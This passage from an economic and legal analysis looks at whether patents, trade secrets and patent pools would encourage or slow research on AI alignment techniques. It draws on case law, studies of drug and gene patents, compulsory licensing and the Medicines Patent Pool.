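Other companies are also filing for patents. *Systems and Methods for Generating a Guardrail Data Structure* (2026), a US application, covers a safeguard for chat systems in which a language model uses people's interactions to regroup content. Patsnap, which sells patent data, lists filings on human-feedback systems by Google and a smaller firm, AI Redefined. One frontier developer's promise not to sue would not bind any of these companies.

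### Why a hidden training method is hard to protect

A patent on a training method can be hard to enforce. To win a lawsuit, the patent owner must show that a rival carried out every step, but the rival trains its models inside its own data centres. The models' behaviour may not reveal the method either, since two models can refuse the same request after quite different training. A court can order the rival to hand over records, but the owner first needs plausible grounds to sue.

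In the example, the finder could recover its missing $18 million by charging each of the four rivals $4.5 million. If it could prove use by only two of them, it would need $9 million from each. If it could prove use by only one, it would need the full $18 million from that company, which is more than the $12 million the technique is worth to it.

A rival could also avoid an American patent by training the model abroad and selling access to American customers, because the patent covers only training in the United States. American law forbids importing a product made by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit held that this rule applies to manufactured goods, not information. A trained model looks more like information, although a court might disagree.

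Patents on training may therefore be easiest to enforce against developers that publish their methods, because a detailed technical report contains much of the evidence a patent owner needs, while secretive competitors disclose almost none of it. This gives developers a reason to keep their methods secret, which is bad for a field that depends on researchers sharing what they learn.

According to PatentVest, OpenAI patents product features because competitors can see and copy them, but keeps its training recipes secret unless it has already published them. This fits the visible filings, but applications from roughly early 2025 onwards were still confidential at the time of the study, so a recent change of policy on alignment research would not have shown up yet.

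### Secrecy is faster, but it has risks

A patent also takes time. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found that OpenAI had paid for accelerated examination and received some patents within nine or ten months. That is quick for a patent, but by then the developer may have replaced the model and perhaps the training recipe. A developer can keep a method secret immediately, whereas patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, so rivals can see how the method works even if the patent is never granted.

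Basic ideas stay useful longer than the details of a recipe. Human-feedback training was still the main alignment method in 2026, nine years after a paper made it public. A patent filed in 2017 could have run until 2037 and might have been extremely valuable. Secrecy seems better suited to the details, and patents to basic ideas that rivals would eventually discover themselves.

A company has limited time to choose between patenting a technique and keeping it secret. In *Celanese v. ITC* (2024), the Federal Circuit held that a company could not patent a secret process after selling products made with it for more than a year. A developer that sells access to a model made with a secret technique probably has about a year to decide. If it chooses secrecy, a rival may later discover and patent the same method. American law gives the first user a defence if it used the method commercially in the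 United States for at least a year before the rival applied or published. A newer user would have to challenge the patent, pay for a licence or stop using the method.

### What the developers promise

OpenAI has promised to use its patents only defensively. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates the pledge to 11 October 2024. Two months earlier, IPKat had suggested that OpenAI's hurry to obtain patents might mean it intended to enforce them or use them in licensing talks. That hurry is compatible with the pledge, since a company needs its own patents to countersue.

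OpenAI's promise has broad exceptions. According to *Our approach to patents* (2025), it lapses if someone threatens or brings a claim against the company, helps others to do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". OpenAI does not define harm. A competitor that takes its customers harms it commercially, and a researcher who publishes a way around its safeguards arguably harms it too. *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), by patent lawyers at the firm MBHB, argues that the statement promises less than it appears to.

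It is also unclear whether anyone could hold OpenAI to its patent pledge. The closest precedent is *Moderna v. Pfizer/BioNTech*, a British case about Moderna's promise not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. In 2024 the High Court ruled that the promise did not protect Pfizer and BioNTech after Moderna revised it in March 2022. *OpenAI's patent pledge*, a journal article, calls this the first judicial analysis of such a pledge and uses it to examine whether OpenAI could revoke its own. A company planning to build on one of OpenAI's patented methods would be safer with a signed licence.

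Anthropic has gone further towards binding commitments, at least with some companies. *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) reports that Anthropic helped found the Shared AI License Foundation, whose members license their patents on AI foundation models to one another without royalties. Neither OpenAI nor Google had joined by April 2026.

None of these promises requires a company to reveal anything. Law professor Shubha Ghosh notes that OpenAI can still enforce its copyrights, contracts and trade secrets (Syracuse University College of Law, *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*).

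## Do patents bring more research, and do they slow its use?

Frontier developers seldom patent alignment techniques, but they could start, and *Ex parte Desjardins* has made such patents easier to get. A patent could pay for research that nobody would otherwise do. It also lets the owner restrict use of the result for years, possibly for as long as anyone wants to use it. Patents seem to encourage drug research, but there is little evidence that they encourage research in other fields. The evidence on whether they slow later work is mixed, and it is more worrying for computing than for medicine.

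### The trade-off in the length of a patent

In the earlier example, the finder was $18 million short of covering the technique's $30 million cost. With a patent, it could close the gap by licensing the technique to two of its four rivals for $9 million each, so the research would go ahead. But for each company left without a license, that company misses out on $12 million in benefits and outsiders miss out on $20 million. With three companies using the technique, the net benefit to society is $66 million, compared with zero if the research isn't done and $130 million if all five companies use it.

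Two more licences would bring the owner another 18, but the owner may still refuse them because it competes with the companies that want them. If two products are equally safe, their makers may have to compete on price, so the owner might earn 15 more by keeping the technique to itself than by sharing it with a particular rival. The technique is worth only 12 to that rival, so the rival would not pay enough to change the owner's mind. Most of the owner's 15 would come at the expense of customers and the rival, and outsiders would still lose their 20.

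The economist William Nordhaus (1967), in *The Optimal Life of a Patent*, studied how long patents should last. A longer patent raises the reward for inventing, so companies take on more research. It also prolongs the restriction on using inventions that companies would have made for a smaller reward.

Suppose the technique in the example stays useful for ten years and its benefits arrive evenly. A rival gains 1.2 a year from it and will pay at most that much. If the owner licenses the technique to only two rivals, it collects at most 2.4 a year, so it needs at least seven and a half years to recover its missing 18.

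| Length of patent | Licence income | Does anyone do the research? | Loss from leaving out two rivals | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12 | No | None, as there is no technique | 0 |
| 7.5 years | 18 | Yes | 48 | 82 |
| 10 years | 24 | Yes | 64 | 66 |

The best patent for this technique lasts seven and a half years. A shorter one achieves nothing, and a longer one only adds to the loss. But governments set one term for many inventions with different costs. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate Nordhaus's argument for that situation. A company pursues an invention if

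chance of success × years of monopoly × yearly profit ≥ cost of the research

The years of monopoly are the patent term or the useful life of the invention, whichever is shorter. Adding a year to the term is worthwhile if

extra inventions × average net value of each to society > loss from one more year of restriction on inventions that companies would have made anyway

The right patent length therefore differs between fields. If companies would write most new software without patents but would not develop most new drugs without them, software patents should be shorter than drug patents. Budish and colleagues also suggest that research on preventing disease might deserve longer patents than research on treating it, if companies capture less of the value of prevention.

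That last argument supports long patents on alignment techniques, which also prevent harm, only if the patent owner can charge those who benefit. If the technique in the example cost 70 to find, even a perfect patent would not cover that cost, because the five companies together gain only 60 from it. Most of the benefit goes to outsiders, who need no licence.

An American patent lasts 20 years from the application, while a training recipe may be out of date in five. A patent on that recipe would cover its entire useful life, so others could use it freely only after it was obsolete. Cutting the term to 10 years would not change this. The expiry date would matter only for basic ideas that stay useful for longer.

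*A Minimum Optimal Patent Term* objects to Nordhaus's assumption that all research happens at a fixed time. Suppose a five-year patent is too short to justify a project today, so a company waits ten years for the market to grow, and its patent expires in year 15. With an eight-year patent, the company might start now, and everyone could use the invention freely from year 8. Up to some minimum length, a longer patent can bring both earlier invention and earlier free use. This is a good argument against very short patents, but it gives little reason to think 20 years is too short for AI.

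### Does research respond to stronger patents?

The hardest quantity to measure in Nordhaus's trade-off is the number of extra inventions, since a researcher has to estimate what companies would have invented under a different law. Several economists have looked at what happened when countries strengthened their patents. Budish and colleagues review this work:

- Sakakibara and Branstetter studied Japan's reforms of 1988 and found no sign that Japanese firms did more research as a result.
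- Qian examined new pharmaceutical patent laws in 26 countries between 1978 and 2002, and Lerner examined major changes in 60 countries over 150 years. Neither found a measurable increase in domestic research.
- Abrams found a large response to a change in the American patent term. An extra 114 days went with 21 per cent more patent applications, which would imply 66 per cent more for an extra year. But many applicants had timed their applications around the change, which could account for most or all of the increase.

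These results don't show that patents fail to encourage research, because companies invent for a world market and a longer patent in one smaller country may barely change what they expect to earn. Budish and colleagues conclude that after almost half a century there was "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on how strongly research responds to the length of patents. A later review by Williams, quoted in Jotwell, reaches the same conclusion about both longer and broader patents.

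Companies can also earn back the cost of research without patents. The economist F. M. Scherer (2015) simulated markets in which an innovator has no patent but gets a head start, learns to produce more cheaply than its imitators and builds a reputation. In well over half of the simulations, the innovator could expect enough profit to justify the research. Profits fell short most often in small markets and where imitators took customers quickly.

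A head start over competitors could be enough to pay for developing an alignment technique that customers notice, such as one that makes a model follow instructions more accurately. There is hardly any market for a way to detect a model that deceives its overseers, so a head start is less likely to pay for developing one, and a patent would not help much either.

### Why drugs are the best case for patents

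Patents make the most sense when research is costly, copying is cheap and infringement is easy to detect. Drugs meet all three conditions. A company must run years of clinical trials before it can sell a new drug, but a generic manufacturer can copy the drug for a small fraction of the cost. A chemist can analyse a pill to check whether it contains the patented molecule. If imitators could enter the market on the first day, few investors would pay for the trials.

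Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, point to several kinds of evidence that patents matter in the drug industry. Drug companies say so in interviews, developing a drug costs far more than copying it, and companies pay close attention to how long a patent will last after a drug goes on sale when they evaluate investments.

But their study also identifies a weakness in the drug patent system. Companies usually apply for a patent before clinical trials begin, and the 20 years run from the application. A drug that needs three years of trials therefore keeps most of its patent life, while one that needs 18 years has almost none left. Cancer trials usually have to show that patients live longer, which can take many more years when the cancer is at an early stage. For example, a private company paid for a three-year trial in patients whose prostate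 cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early-stage prostate cancer.

Budish and colleagues compared cancer survival rates with the number of clinical trials from 1973 to 2011. About 10 per cent of patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body survived for five years, and nearly 12,000 trials were open to them. For localised cancers, the survival rate was about 70 per cent, but there were only about 6,000 trials. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials.

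To check whether early-stage cancers are simply harder to research, the economists looked at leukaemias and other blood cancers. For these, regulators often accept a change in blood cell counts as evidence that a drug works, so companies need not wait to see how long patients live. Blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate, and among them, better survival did not go with fewer trials. The economists also found that the drop in trials for cancers with better survival rates was steeper for private trials than for public ones. Of roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known funder, essentially all had public funding.

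The economists estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of these delays. They can't tell how much of this loss comes from the fixed patent term and how much from companies' general impatience. Starting the patent term when a product goes on sale would fix only the first cause, while public funding for slow research could help with both.

Alignment research has a similar problem, because a technique for overseeing systems much more capable than today's may have no buyers until those systems exist. AI is developing so quickly that the wait may use up only a few years of a patent, so companies' impatience could be a larger obstacle than the lost patent time. A company racing to release its next model has little reason to pay for a technique it might need two models later.

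The blood-cancer result suggests that finding an early measurement that reliably predicts the eventual outcome could also encourage such research. For alignment, this might be a test that predicts whether a model will behave dangerously after release. But Budish and colleagues warn that an invalid early measurement could attract more research without saving any lives, and a misleading safety test could similarly attract more alignment research without making AI safer.

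### Two studies of human genes

Much research builds on earlier research, so a patent can affect later inventions as well as the one it covers. It can stop a follow-on project even when the project is worth more than it costs and a licence could leave both its developer and the patent owner better off. The two may fail to agree on a licence, or the developer may choose a different project to avoid the trouble.

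The race to sequence the human genome gave economists an unusual chance to measure how restrictions on research affect its use. The publicly funded Human Genome Project posted its data online within 24 hours of sequencing. Celera, a private company, published a draft genome in 2001 but restricted the use of its data. By 2003 the public project had resequenced all of Celera's genes, so the restrictions lasted two years at most.

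*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced with 2,851 that the public project sequenced in the same year. By 2009 the Celera genes averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for the public genes. About 3 per cent of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the public genes.

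Part of that gap arose because the public project had sequenced some medically important genes first, so Celera's were less promising on average. Williams therefore also followed individual genes over time and found that research on them increased once the restrictions ended. In a third test, she compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene would fall into. Research on the 2003 group lost about a year of progress and showed no sign of catching up. Overall, she estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

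Williams's figures don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera, because its entry may have pushed the public project to work faster, which she did not try to measure. Some researchers may also have switched to other genes, in which case total research fell by less than her figures suggest.

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, studied actual gene patents and got a different answer. They matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes already looked more valuable before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison would have made patents look better for research than they were. They corrected for this in two ways, one of which used differences in how readily individual examiners grant patents. They found that, on average, gene patents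 had no important effect on later work.

The results most likely differ because Celera restricted its data with a contract, not a patent. Anyone can read a patent and learn from it without signing anything, but scientists who wanted to see Celera's data had to accept terms that banned redistribution. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities and nonprofit institutes paid between $7,500 and $15,000 for each laboratory. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but one told Williams she was unsure whether she could share it with her own graduate students.

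Companies with an idea for a product also had to negotiate a licence with Celera, which was developing its own gene-based products. Explaining the idea in enough detail to get a licence risked giving it to a competitor. Companies seeking a licence from a patent owner can face the same risk, so it can't by itself explain why the two studies differ.

Secret alignment research is closer to Celera's data than to a gene patent. It is also harder to build on, because Celera let people see its data if they accepted its terms, while outside researchers may not even know that a secret training method exists. If restrictions on information do more damage than restrictions on use, replacing some trade secrets with patents could help follow-on research, even though patent owners could charge for using the methods.

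### What happened when owners lost control of their patents

Another way to measure the effect of patents is to look at what happens when an owner loses one. In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman (2014) used decisions of the Federal Circuit, which assigns judges to cases at random. Some judges are more likely than others to strike down a patent, so chance partly determines which patents survive. Galasso and Schankerman could therefore separate the effect of losing a patent from other differences between strong and weak patents.

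On average, striking down a patent led to 50 per cent more citations of it in later patents. The effect appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. It came entirely from cases in which a large company lost a patent and small firms then built on the invention.

This study is the closest of the group to AI, and its result counts against patenting alignment techniques. Frontier developers are large, and many people who might improve their techniques work at small laboratories and startups. If a large developer patented a basic interpretability method, small firms might avoid building on it. However, patents that reach an appeals court are more valuable and more contested than most, so the result may not apply to other patents. Williams also notes in her Celera study that patent citations miss later work that nobody patents,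 which would include much alignment research.

Governments have sometimes used compulsory licensing, which leaves a patent in force but lets others use the invention without the owner's consent. In 1918 the United States did this with all enemy-owned American patents. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, compared areas of chemistry with and without such licences, using data on nearly 130,000 inventions. They found that licensing increased invention by Americans by 20 per cent.

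In wartime, the United States confiscated 4,706 German-owned patents and licensed 1,246 of them to American firms, which paid royalties and got no exclusive rights. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* that invention in the affected fields in Germany was 28 per cent higher afterwards. One possible reason is that new competition pushed German firms to find something better. But those firms had not expected the policy, and companies that expected to lose control of every valuable patent might do less research.

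Compulsory licensing would work very well in the alignment example. If a regulator set the fee at 4.5, all four rivals would pay, the finder would recover its 18 and society would get the full 130. But the regulator would need to know the cost of the research, including projects that failed, and find out who was using the technique.

The third case is AT&T's 1956 antitrust settlement, which made its telephone group, the Bell System, license all its existing patents for free. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) matched each Bell patent with similar patents from other companies and compared how much later invention built on the two groups. The settlement led to a lasting increase in such invention, but only outside telecommunications. In an earlier version, Watzinger and colleagues (2017) put the overall increase at 17 per cent and found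 that it came mainly from young and small companies.

The settlement let Bell keep its monopoly in telecommunications. A newcomer could use Bell's patents to build a better telephone exchange, but Bell controlled the network and bought equipment from its own manufacturer. The free licences helped most in markets that Bell did not dominate. Likewise, a free licence to an alignment technique may do little for a new company that can't afford to train a competitive model, but it could do more for universities, testing companies and developers of specialised systems.

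None of these studies can show whether patents are good overall, because they start with inventions that already exist. If someone invented something only because they hoped to patent it, the extra follow-on work after the patent ends would not have been possible without the prospect of a patent.

### How far alignment techniques resemble drugs

Like drugs, alignment techniques can be expensive to find and cheap to copy, but they lack most of the features that make drug patents work.

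| Feature | A typical drug | A typical alignment technique |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | Very high, mostly because of trials | From thousands of dollars to many millions |
| Cost of copying | Low | Low if the developer publishes the details, higher if a rival must rebuild the data and software |
| Detecting a copy | Analyse the pill | Hard for training methods, easier for features that users can see |
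| Avoiding the patent | A different molecule needs its own trials | Changing one step may be enough |
| Useful life | Often longer than the patent | Often a few years, though basic ideas last longer |
| Who benefits | Mainly patients, who pay directly or through insurers and governments | Developers and customers, but also bystanders who pay nothing |
| Earning money without a patent | Difficult once generic versions arrive | A head start, a good reputation or secrecy may be enough |

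Clinical trials make drug research expensive, which is why companies need patents, but they also make those patents more valuable. They give buyers good evidence that a drug works and make it expensive for a rival to switch to a slightly different molecule. No regulator requires anything similar for a new way of training a model to be honest, so a rival can change the method slightly and sell the result at once.

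Human-feedback training and Anthropic's constitutional method both spread without a patent monopoly. But both improved products, which gave their inventors other reasons to develop them, so they are weak evidence about techniques with no commercial use.

Patents may be more useful to small firms that don't train large models. Suppose a startup invents a better way to monitor AI agents. It can't profit from a head start in selling chatbots, and if it explains the method to a frontier developer, the developer could copy it. Arrow described this difficulty with selling information. A patent lets the startup show its method to potential buyers and still charge for it. The startup would also want to license the method to every developer it could, because it has no chatbot of its own to protect.

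Patents best encourage research on a monitoring tool when the tool is a visible product and its buyers can measure how well it performs and have their own reasons to pay. Buyers would lack those reasons for a method that prevents a rare catastrophe, even if it met the other two conditions. Even when patents encourage research, a tool's developer may need permission from several patent owners, each of whom can charge a fee or refuse.

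## When does pooling patents help?

A startup that builds a tool for monitoring AI agents might need five patents that belong to five other companies. Whether pooling them would help depends on whether they are complements or substitutes. Patents are complements if a user needs them together, such as one on reading an agent's plan and one on blocking a dangerous step. They are substitutes if a user can choose between them, such as patents on two ways of spotting the same dangerous plan. Pooling complements usually makes a technology cheaper and spreads it further, while pooling substitutes makes it more expensive and seems to reduce invention. Alignment techniques include both kinds, but companies have patented so few of them that a pool would be of little use today.

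### Five fees or one

Royalty stacking occurs when one product needs patents from many owners and each owner charges a separate fee. In *Promoting Competition*, Gallini (2015) credits the French economist Cournot with describing the underlying problem in 1838.

Suppose every potential user would adopt the technology if it were free, and nobody would at a total fee of 1. In between, each increase in the fee drives away the same number of users, so a total fee of 0.3 loses 30 per cent of them:

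share of potential users who adopt = 1 − total fee

Five owners each hold a patent that every user needs, and each sets its own fee. If the other four charge r between them, an owner that charges f earns

f × (1 − r − f)

This is highest when f is (1 − r)/2, half of what remains after the other owners' fees. All five owners are in the same position, so each charges 1/6. (The other four then charge 4/6 in total, which leaves 2/6, and half of that is 1/6.) The total fee is 5/6, only 1/6 of potential users adopt the technology, and the owners together earn 5/6 × 1/6 = 5/36.

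A pool that sells all five patents in one licence earns the most by charging 1/2. Half of the potential users then adopt, and the owners' joint income rises to 1/4. The pool charges less and earns more because separate owners ignore how their fees reduce one another's income. An owner acting alone would not cut its fee from 1/6 to 1/10, because its own income would fall from about 0.028 to 0.023, even though the other four would gain about 0.044 between them.

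| Arrangement | Total fee | Share who adopt | Owners' joint income | Users' gain after paying the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate owners | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5/36 (0.14) | 0.01 |
| Four in a pool, one outside | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 (0.22) | 0.06 |
| All five in a pool | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 (0.25) | 0.13 |
| Free use | 0 | All | 0 | 0.50 |

The second row shows why a pool can be hard to assemble. The owner that stays outside earns 1/9, more than twice the 1/20 it would earn as one of five equal members. The four that join earn 1/36 each, the same as they would without a pool. So every owner would prefer to stay out while the others form a pool. Standards bodies partly remedy this by asking owners to promise fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms in advance.

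The calculation also assumes that the owners care only about licence income. Gallini warns that a pool of complementary patents may not be beneficial if its members have a stake in products that compete with those of the pool's customers. Frontier developers would often have such a stake. A developer that sells its own monitored agents might prefer a high pool fee that makes the startup's tool expensive, even if the pool earned less.

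### A pool of rival methods

Now suppose the five patents cover five equally good ways of spotting a dangerous plan, so a user needs only one. If the owners compete, each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the others, so the fee falls towards zero and almost everyone adopts the technology. If the owners form a pool, they can charge 1/2 and share the income, and half of the potential users go without. The pool charges the same fee as it did for complements, but here that fee is much higher than the one competition would produce.

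A regulator might therefore want to allow pools of complements and forbid pools of substitutes, but the two are often hard to tell apart. Whether patents are complements or substitutes can even depend on their price. A cautious developer may run two monitoring methods if they are cheap, since each catches some things the other misses, but it will pick one if they are expensive.

*Efficient Patent Pools* (Lerner and Tirole, 2004) proposes letting every member keep licensing its own patents outside the pool, a test that avoids having to sort patents into complements and substitutes. If a pool of five substitutes earns 0.25, each member gets 0.05. A member that offered its own patent separately for 0.4 would attract 60 per cent of potential users and earn 0.24. The others would have to cut their prices too, and the pool could not sustain its high fee.

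In a pool of complements, the right to license separately changes nothing. A user who bought one patent separately would still need the other four, and buying all five from their owners would cost 5/6 instead of 1/2 from the pool. Lerner and Tirole show that, in their model, this right matters if and only if the pool would otherwise make society worse off. A regulator could therefore require separate licensing of every pool without first deciding which kind it was. Separate licensing also helps someone who wants one patent for a purpose unrelated to the pool.

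The right does little good if the members quietly agree not to use it. It mainly protects against high prices for existing inventions, but a pool can also do harm by giving its members less reason to look for better ones.

### Sewing machines and the New Deal

The first American patent pool, the Sewing Machine Combination, lasted from 1856 to 1877. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2009) tracks both the number of patents and the number of stitches a machine could sew per minute. The second measure is useful because a company may file fewer patents without inventing less. By both measures, invention appears to have slowed as soon as the pool began, among members and outsiders alike, and picked up only after the pool dissolved. Some inventors seem to have turned to inferior technologies that did not compete directly with the pool's.

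One industry could be a special case, so Lampe and Moser (2016), in *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, studied 20 industries. During the New Deal of the 1930s, American regulators tolerated pools that antitrust law would normally have discouraged. The economists compared changes in patenting between technologies with and without pooled patents. Each additional patent in a pool was associated with a 14 per cent decline in patenting. In an earlier version, also titled *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, they estimated that creating a pool reduced patenting by 16 per cent. They traced the decline to technologies in which competing companies had pooled patents on substitutes.

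A patent pool may discourage research by reducing what a company gains from improving its method. Before the pool forms, a company with a better method can take customers from a rival. Afterwards, both methods earn money for the same pool, so the income from a better one partly replaces income the company already shares. The US government similarly accused carmakers of slowing research through an agreement on emission-control patents.

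One weakness of the comparison between technologies is that companies may have tended to form pools in fields that were already running out of ideas, where patenting might have fallen anyway. The New Deal pools also faced much less scrutiny than a modern pool would. The results are better evidence against combining rivals' methods than against pools in general.

In The Conversation's *Pharma's expensive gaming of the drug patent system is successfully countered*, the economist Lucy Xiaolu Wang writes that pools gradually disappeared after a 1945 Supreme Court decision increased scrutiny of them. They returned in the 1990s to deal with licensing problems in information technology. According to the law blog Written Description (2019), Robert Merges and Michael Mattioli studied two high-tech pools, found enormous savings, and concluded that critics of pools have a high burden to show that the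 costs are greater. However, those savings came from simpler licensing, while Lampe and Moser measured invention. A pool could make existing technology much cheaper to use and still slow the development of better technology.

### How the Medicines Patent Pool works

The Medicines Patent Pool helps generic manufacturers sell patented drugs in poorer countries. The health organisation Unitaid created it in 2010 and is still its main funder. The pool asks a patent owner for a licence covering a list of countries, then offers sublicences on standard terms to manufacturers that can meet its quality requirements. Several manufacturers can hold a sublicence for the same drug.

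Patent owners contribute to the Medicines Patent Pool voluntarily. It has signed agreements with 22 of them, including drug companies such as ViiV, Gilead and Novartis and public bodies such as the University of Chile (Medicines Patent Pool, 2025). In many poor countries, a drug company could expect to spend more negotiating a licence than it would earn from it. Galasso and Schankerman (2020), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, suggest that the pool makes licensing worthwhile by taking on the cost of negotiation and bringing the company good publicity.

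More than 60 per cent of the licences examined charged generic manufacturers nothing. About 30 per cent paid a royalty to the patent owner, typically 5 per cent of sales. In the rest, the pool collected the royalty and passed it to local HIV organisations. Some royalties depend on when the drug is sold and who buys it. Medicines Law & Policy's *Medicines Patent Pool signs first Covid-19 licence agreement with Merck Sharp Dohme* (2021) describes a licence for the COVID-19 drug molnupiravir that covered 105 countries and was free during the international emergency. After that, manufacturers owed 5 per cent on sales to the public sector and 10 per cent on private sales.

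Which countries a licence covers matters more than the fee. ViiV's 2025 licence for a long-acting HIV injection covers 133 countries, including every low-income, lower-middle-income and sub-Saharan African country. Roche's 2026 licence for the flu drug baloxavir covers 129, and *MPP Signs Multiple Regional Agreements To Expand Access To Flu Antiviral Medicine* (Santos, 2026) reports that 11 manufacturers have signed up to make it. But *TRIPS to Where?* (Mermelstein and Stevens, 2021) notes that the pool's licences have left out several middle-income countries with many HIV or hepatitis C patients, such as Thailand and Malaysia.

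Drug companies often want to keep larger markets for themselves. Galasso and Schankerman looked at countries with average incomes within $500 of the World Bank's line between lower-middle and upper-middle income. The pool's drug licences covered 56 per cent of cases just below the line and 18 per cent just above it. An AI developer might similarly license an alignment technique to universities and small companies but not to the rivals whose models pose most of the risk.

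### More licences, but not many more launches

The Medicines Patent Pool's estimates of its own effect depend heavily on what it assumes would have happened without it. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) credits products made under its licences with averting 2.2 million deaths, on the assumption that patients would otherwise have had no access to them. A second calculation, which models the difference a pool licence makes, gives 62,000 deaths averted. The second figure better measures the pool's effect, because some manufacturers would have negotiated their own licences without it.

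Galasso and Schankerman compared drugs and countries inside and outside the pool, using data on 173 products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. When a drug entered the pool for a country, the chance that at least one generic manufacturer had a licence there rose from 11 to 84 per cent. The pool might have picked drugs that manufacturers wanted anyway, so the economists also compared the pool's drugs with those it had tried and failed to get. The result was nearly the same. The increase was largest in small countries outside sub-Saharan Africa, where few companies had negotiated before.

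Far fewer drugs reached the market than were licensed. The chance that a licensed manufacturer launched the drug in a given country rose only from 7 to 10 per cent. Licences outside the pool led to a launch 62 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for licences inside it. A manufacturer that wants to sell in one country has to take the pool's whole list of countries, so it gets permission to sell in many places where it has no plans to.

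The original owners also tended to stop selling a drug once it entered the pool, and generic versions took years to arrive, so at first the drug was less likely to be on sale at all. After more than four years, the quantity sold was about 61 per cent higher and total revenue had barely changed, which implies lower prices. These figures come from only 32 countries, mostly outside sub-Saharan Africa, so they leave out many of the places the pool is meant to help.

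In *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool*, Wang (2019) studied the pool's effects using data on drug purchases for developing countries, clinical trials and drug approvals. According to UMass Amherst, adding an HIV drug to the pool for a country raised the generic share of supply there by about seven percentage points. Wang also found a weak increase in later clinical trials and approvals. Companies outside the pool ran more trials with its drugs, while companies in the pool shifted some of their work to new compounds.

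The Medicines Patent Pool is very different from the sewing machine pool, which may explain why their results look opposite. Drug companies in the medicines pool still compete in rich countries, where they earn most of their money, so they have nearly as much reason as before to invent. The pool also does little to combine complementary patents from different owners. Many of the drug combinations that Galasso and Schankerman studied contained patented compounds from only one company. The pool is therefore good evidence for cheap, standard licences, but it provides little evidence about royalty stacking.

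### Would a pool of alignment patents have anything to do?

Alignment techniques are complements in the sense that developers often use them together. A company may train a model with human feedback, give it a written constitution, filter its answers and monitor it when it acts as an agent. Different companies and universities have contributed to these methods, so in that sense the techniques have many owners.

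Royalty stacking occurs only when each technique is patented and users cannot do without it. Few alignment techniques meet both conditions. The basic methods of human-feedback and constitutional training appear to be free for anyone to use, and rivals could probably work around DeepMind's pending patent applications.

If only one of the startup's five techniques were patented and the rest were free, the patent's owner would charge 1/2, the same as a pool, so a pool would change nothing. With two patent owners, a pool would raise the share of users from 1/3 to 1/2, and with five, it would triple that share. The case for a pool would therefore grow if *Ex parte Desjardins* encouraged more companies to patent training methods. The Shared AI License Foundation, whose members license AI patents to one another without royalties, could prevent fees from stacking up among those members.

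A pool for alignment could also follow a proposal from medicine to license techniques before they are needed. Charles Gore, who runs the Medicines Patent Pool, said at the event Santos covered that companies should license drugs for possible pandemics even when there is no market for them yet. Permission would then be in place when the need arose. Techniques for overseeing much more capable AI systems have few buyers today, so their owners would give up little by agreeing to terms now. They might ask for much more once a dangerous system existed and every developer needed the same method.

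Because alignment methods change quickly, the pool would need a rule about improvements. If members could keep later patents out of the pool, one of them might patent an improvement that everyone came to depend on and then charge heavily for it. Requiring members to license their improvements to the pool would prevent this, but it would also make them less eager to fund new ones. Lampe and Moser's results suggest that this drawback is serious, especially if the members own rival methods.

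### A licence does not teach anyone the method

A patent licence gives permission to use an invention but doesn't oblige the owner to explain anything beyond what the patent discloses. Mermelstein and Stevens write that trade secrets and know-how are now often the main barriers to generic medicines. Vaccines and other biological drugs are especially difficult, because a manufacturer must learn many details of the production process.

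The Medicines Patent Pool has had to arrange this teaching separately. In 2021 it set up a programme with the World Health Organization to help manufacturers in poorer countries make mRNA vaccines. By the end of 2025, 13 manufacturers had received training, but only three had completed the technology transfer. Roche's flu licence is easier to use because it comes with help. Medicines Patent Pool's *Baloxavir marboxil* lists technical data, samples of the original drug for comparison tests and assistance with regulatory approval. Medicines Patent Pool's *MPP, SwiftPharma and CSIR sign technology transfer agreement to advance STI prevention* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the pool signed a separate binding agreement with the Belgian company SwiftPharma to move a plant-based manufacturing method to South Africa.

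An alignment pool would face the same problem. A licence to train a model on human preferences would not include the instructions given to the people who rate answers, their ratings, the software that uses them to improve the model, or what the developer learned from failed attempts. Members would have to promise to share these things, and some of this knowledge could help a rival build a more capable model.

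Teaching also takes engineers away from other work, and somebody has to pay for their time. A pool that charged royalties could use them to pay members for that time, though the fee would put off some users. A royalty-free pool would need money from its members or an outside sponsor. Unitaid and other donors provide outside funding for medicines, and Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder of AI safety grants, recently joined them.

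## What do AI companies share under their 2026 patent agreement, and how far may rivals cooperate?

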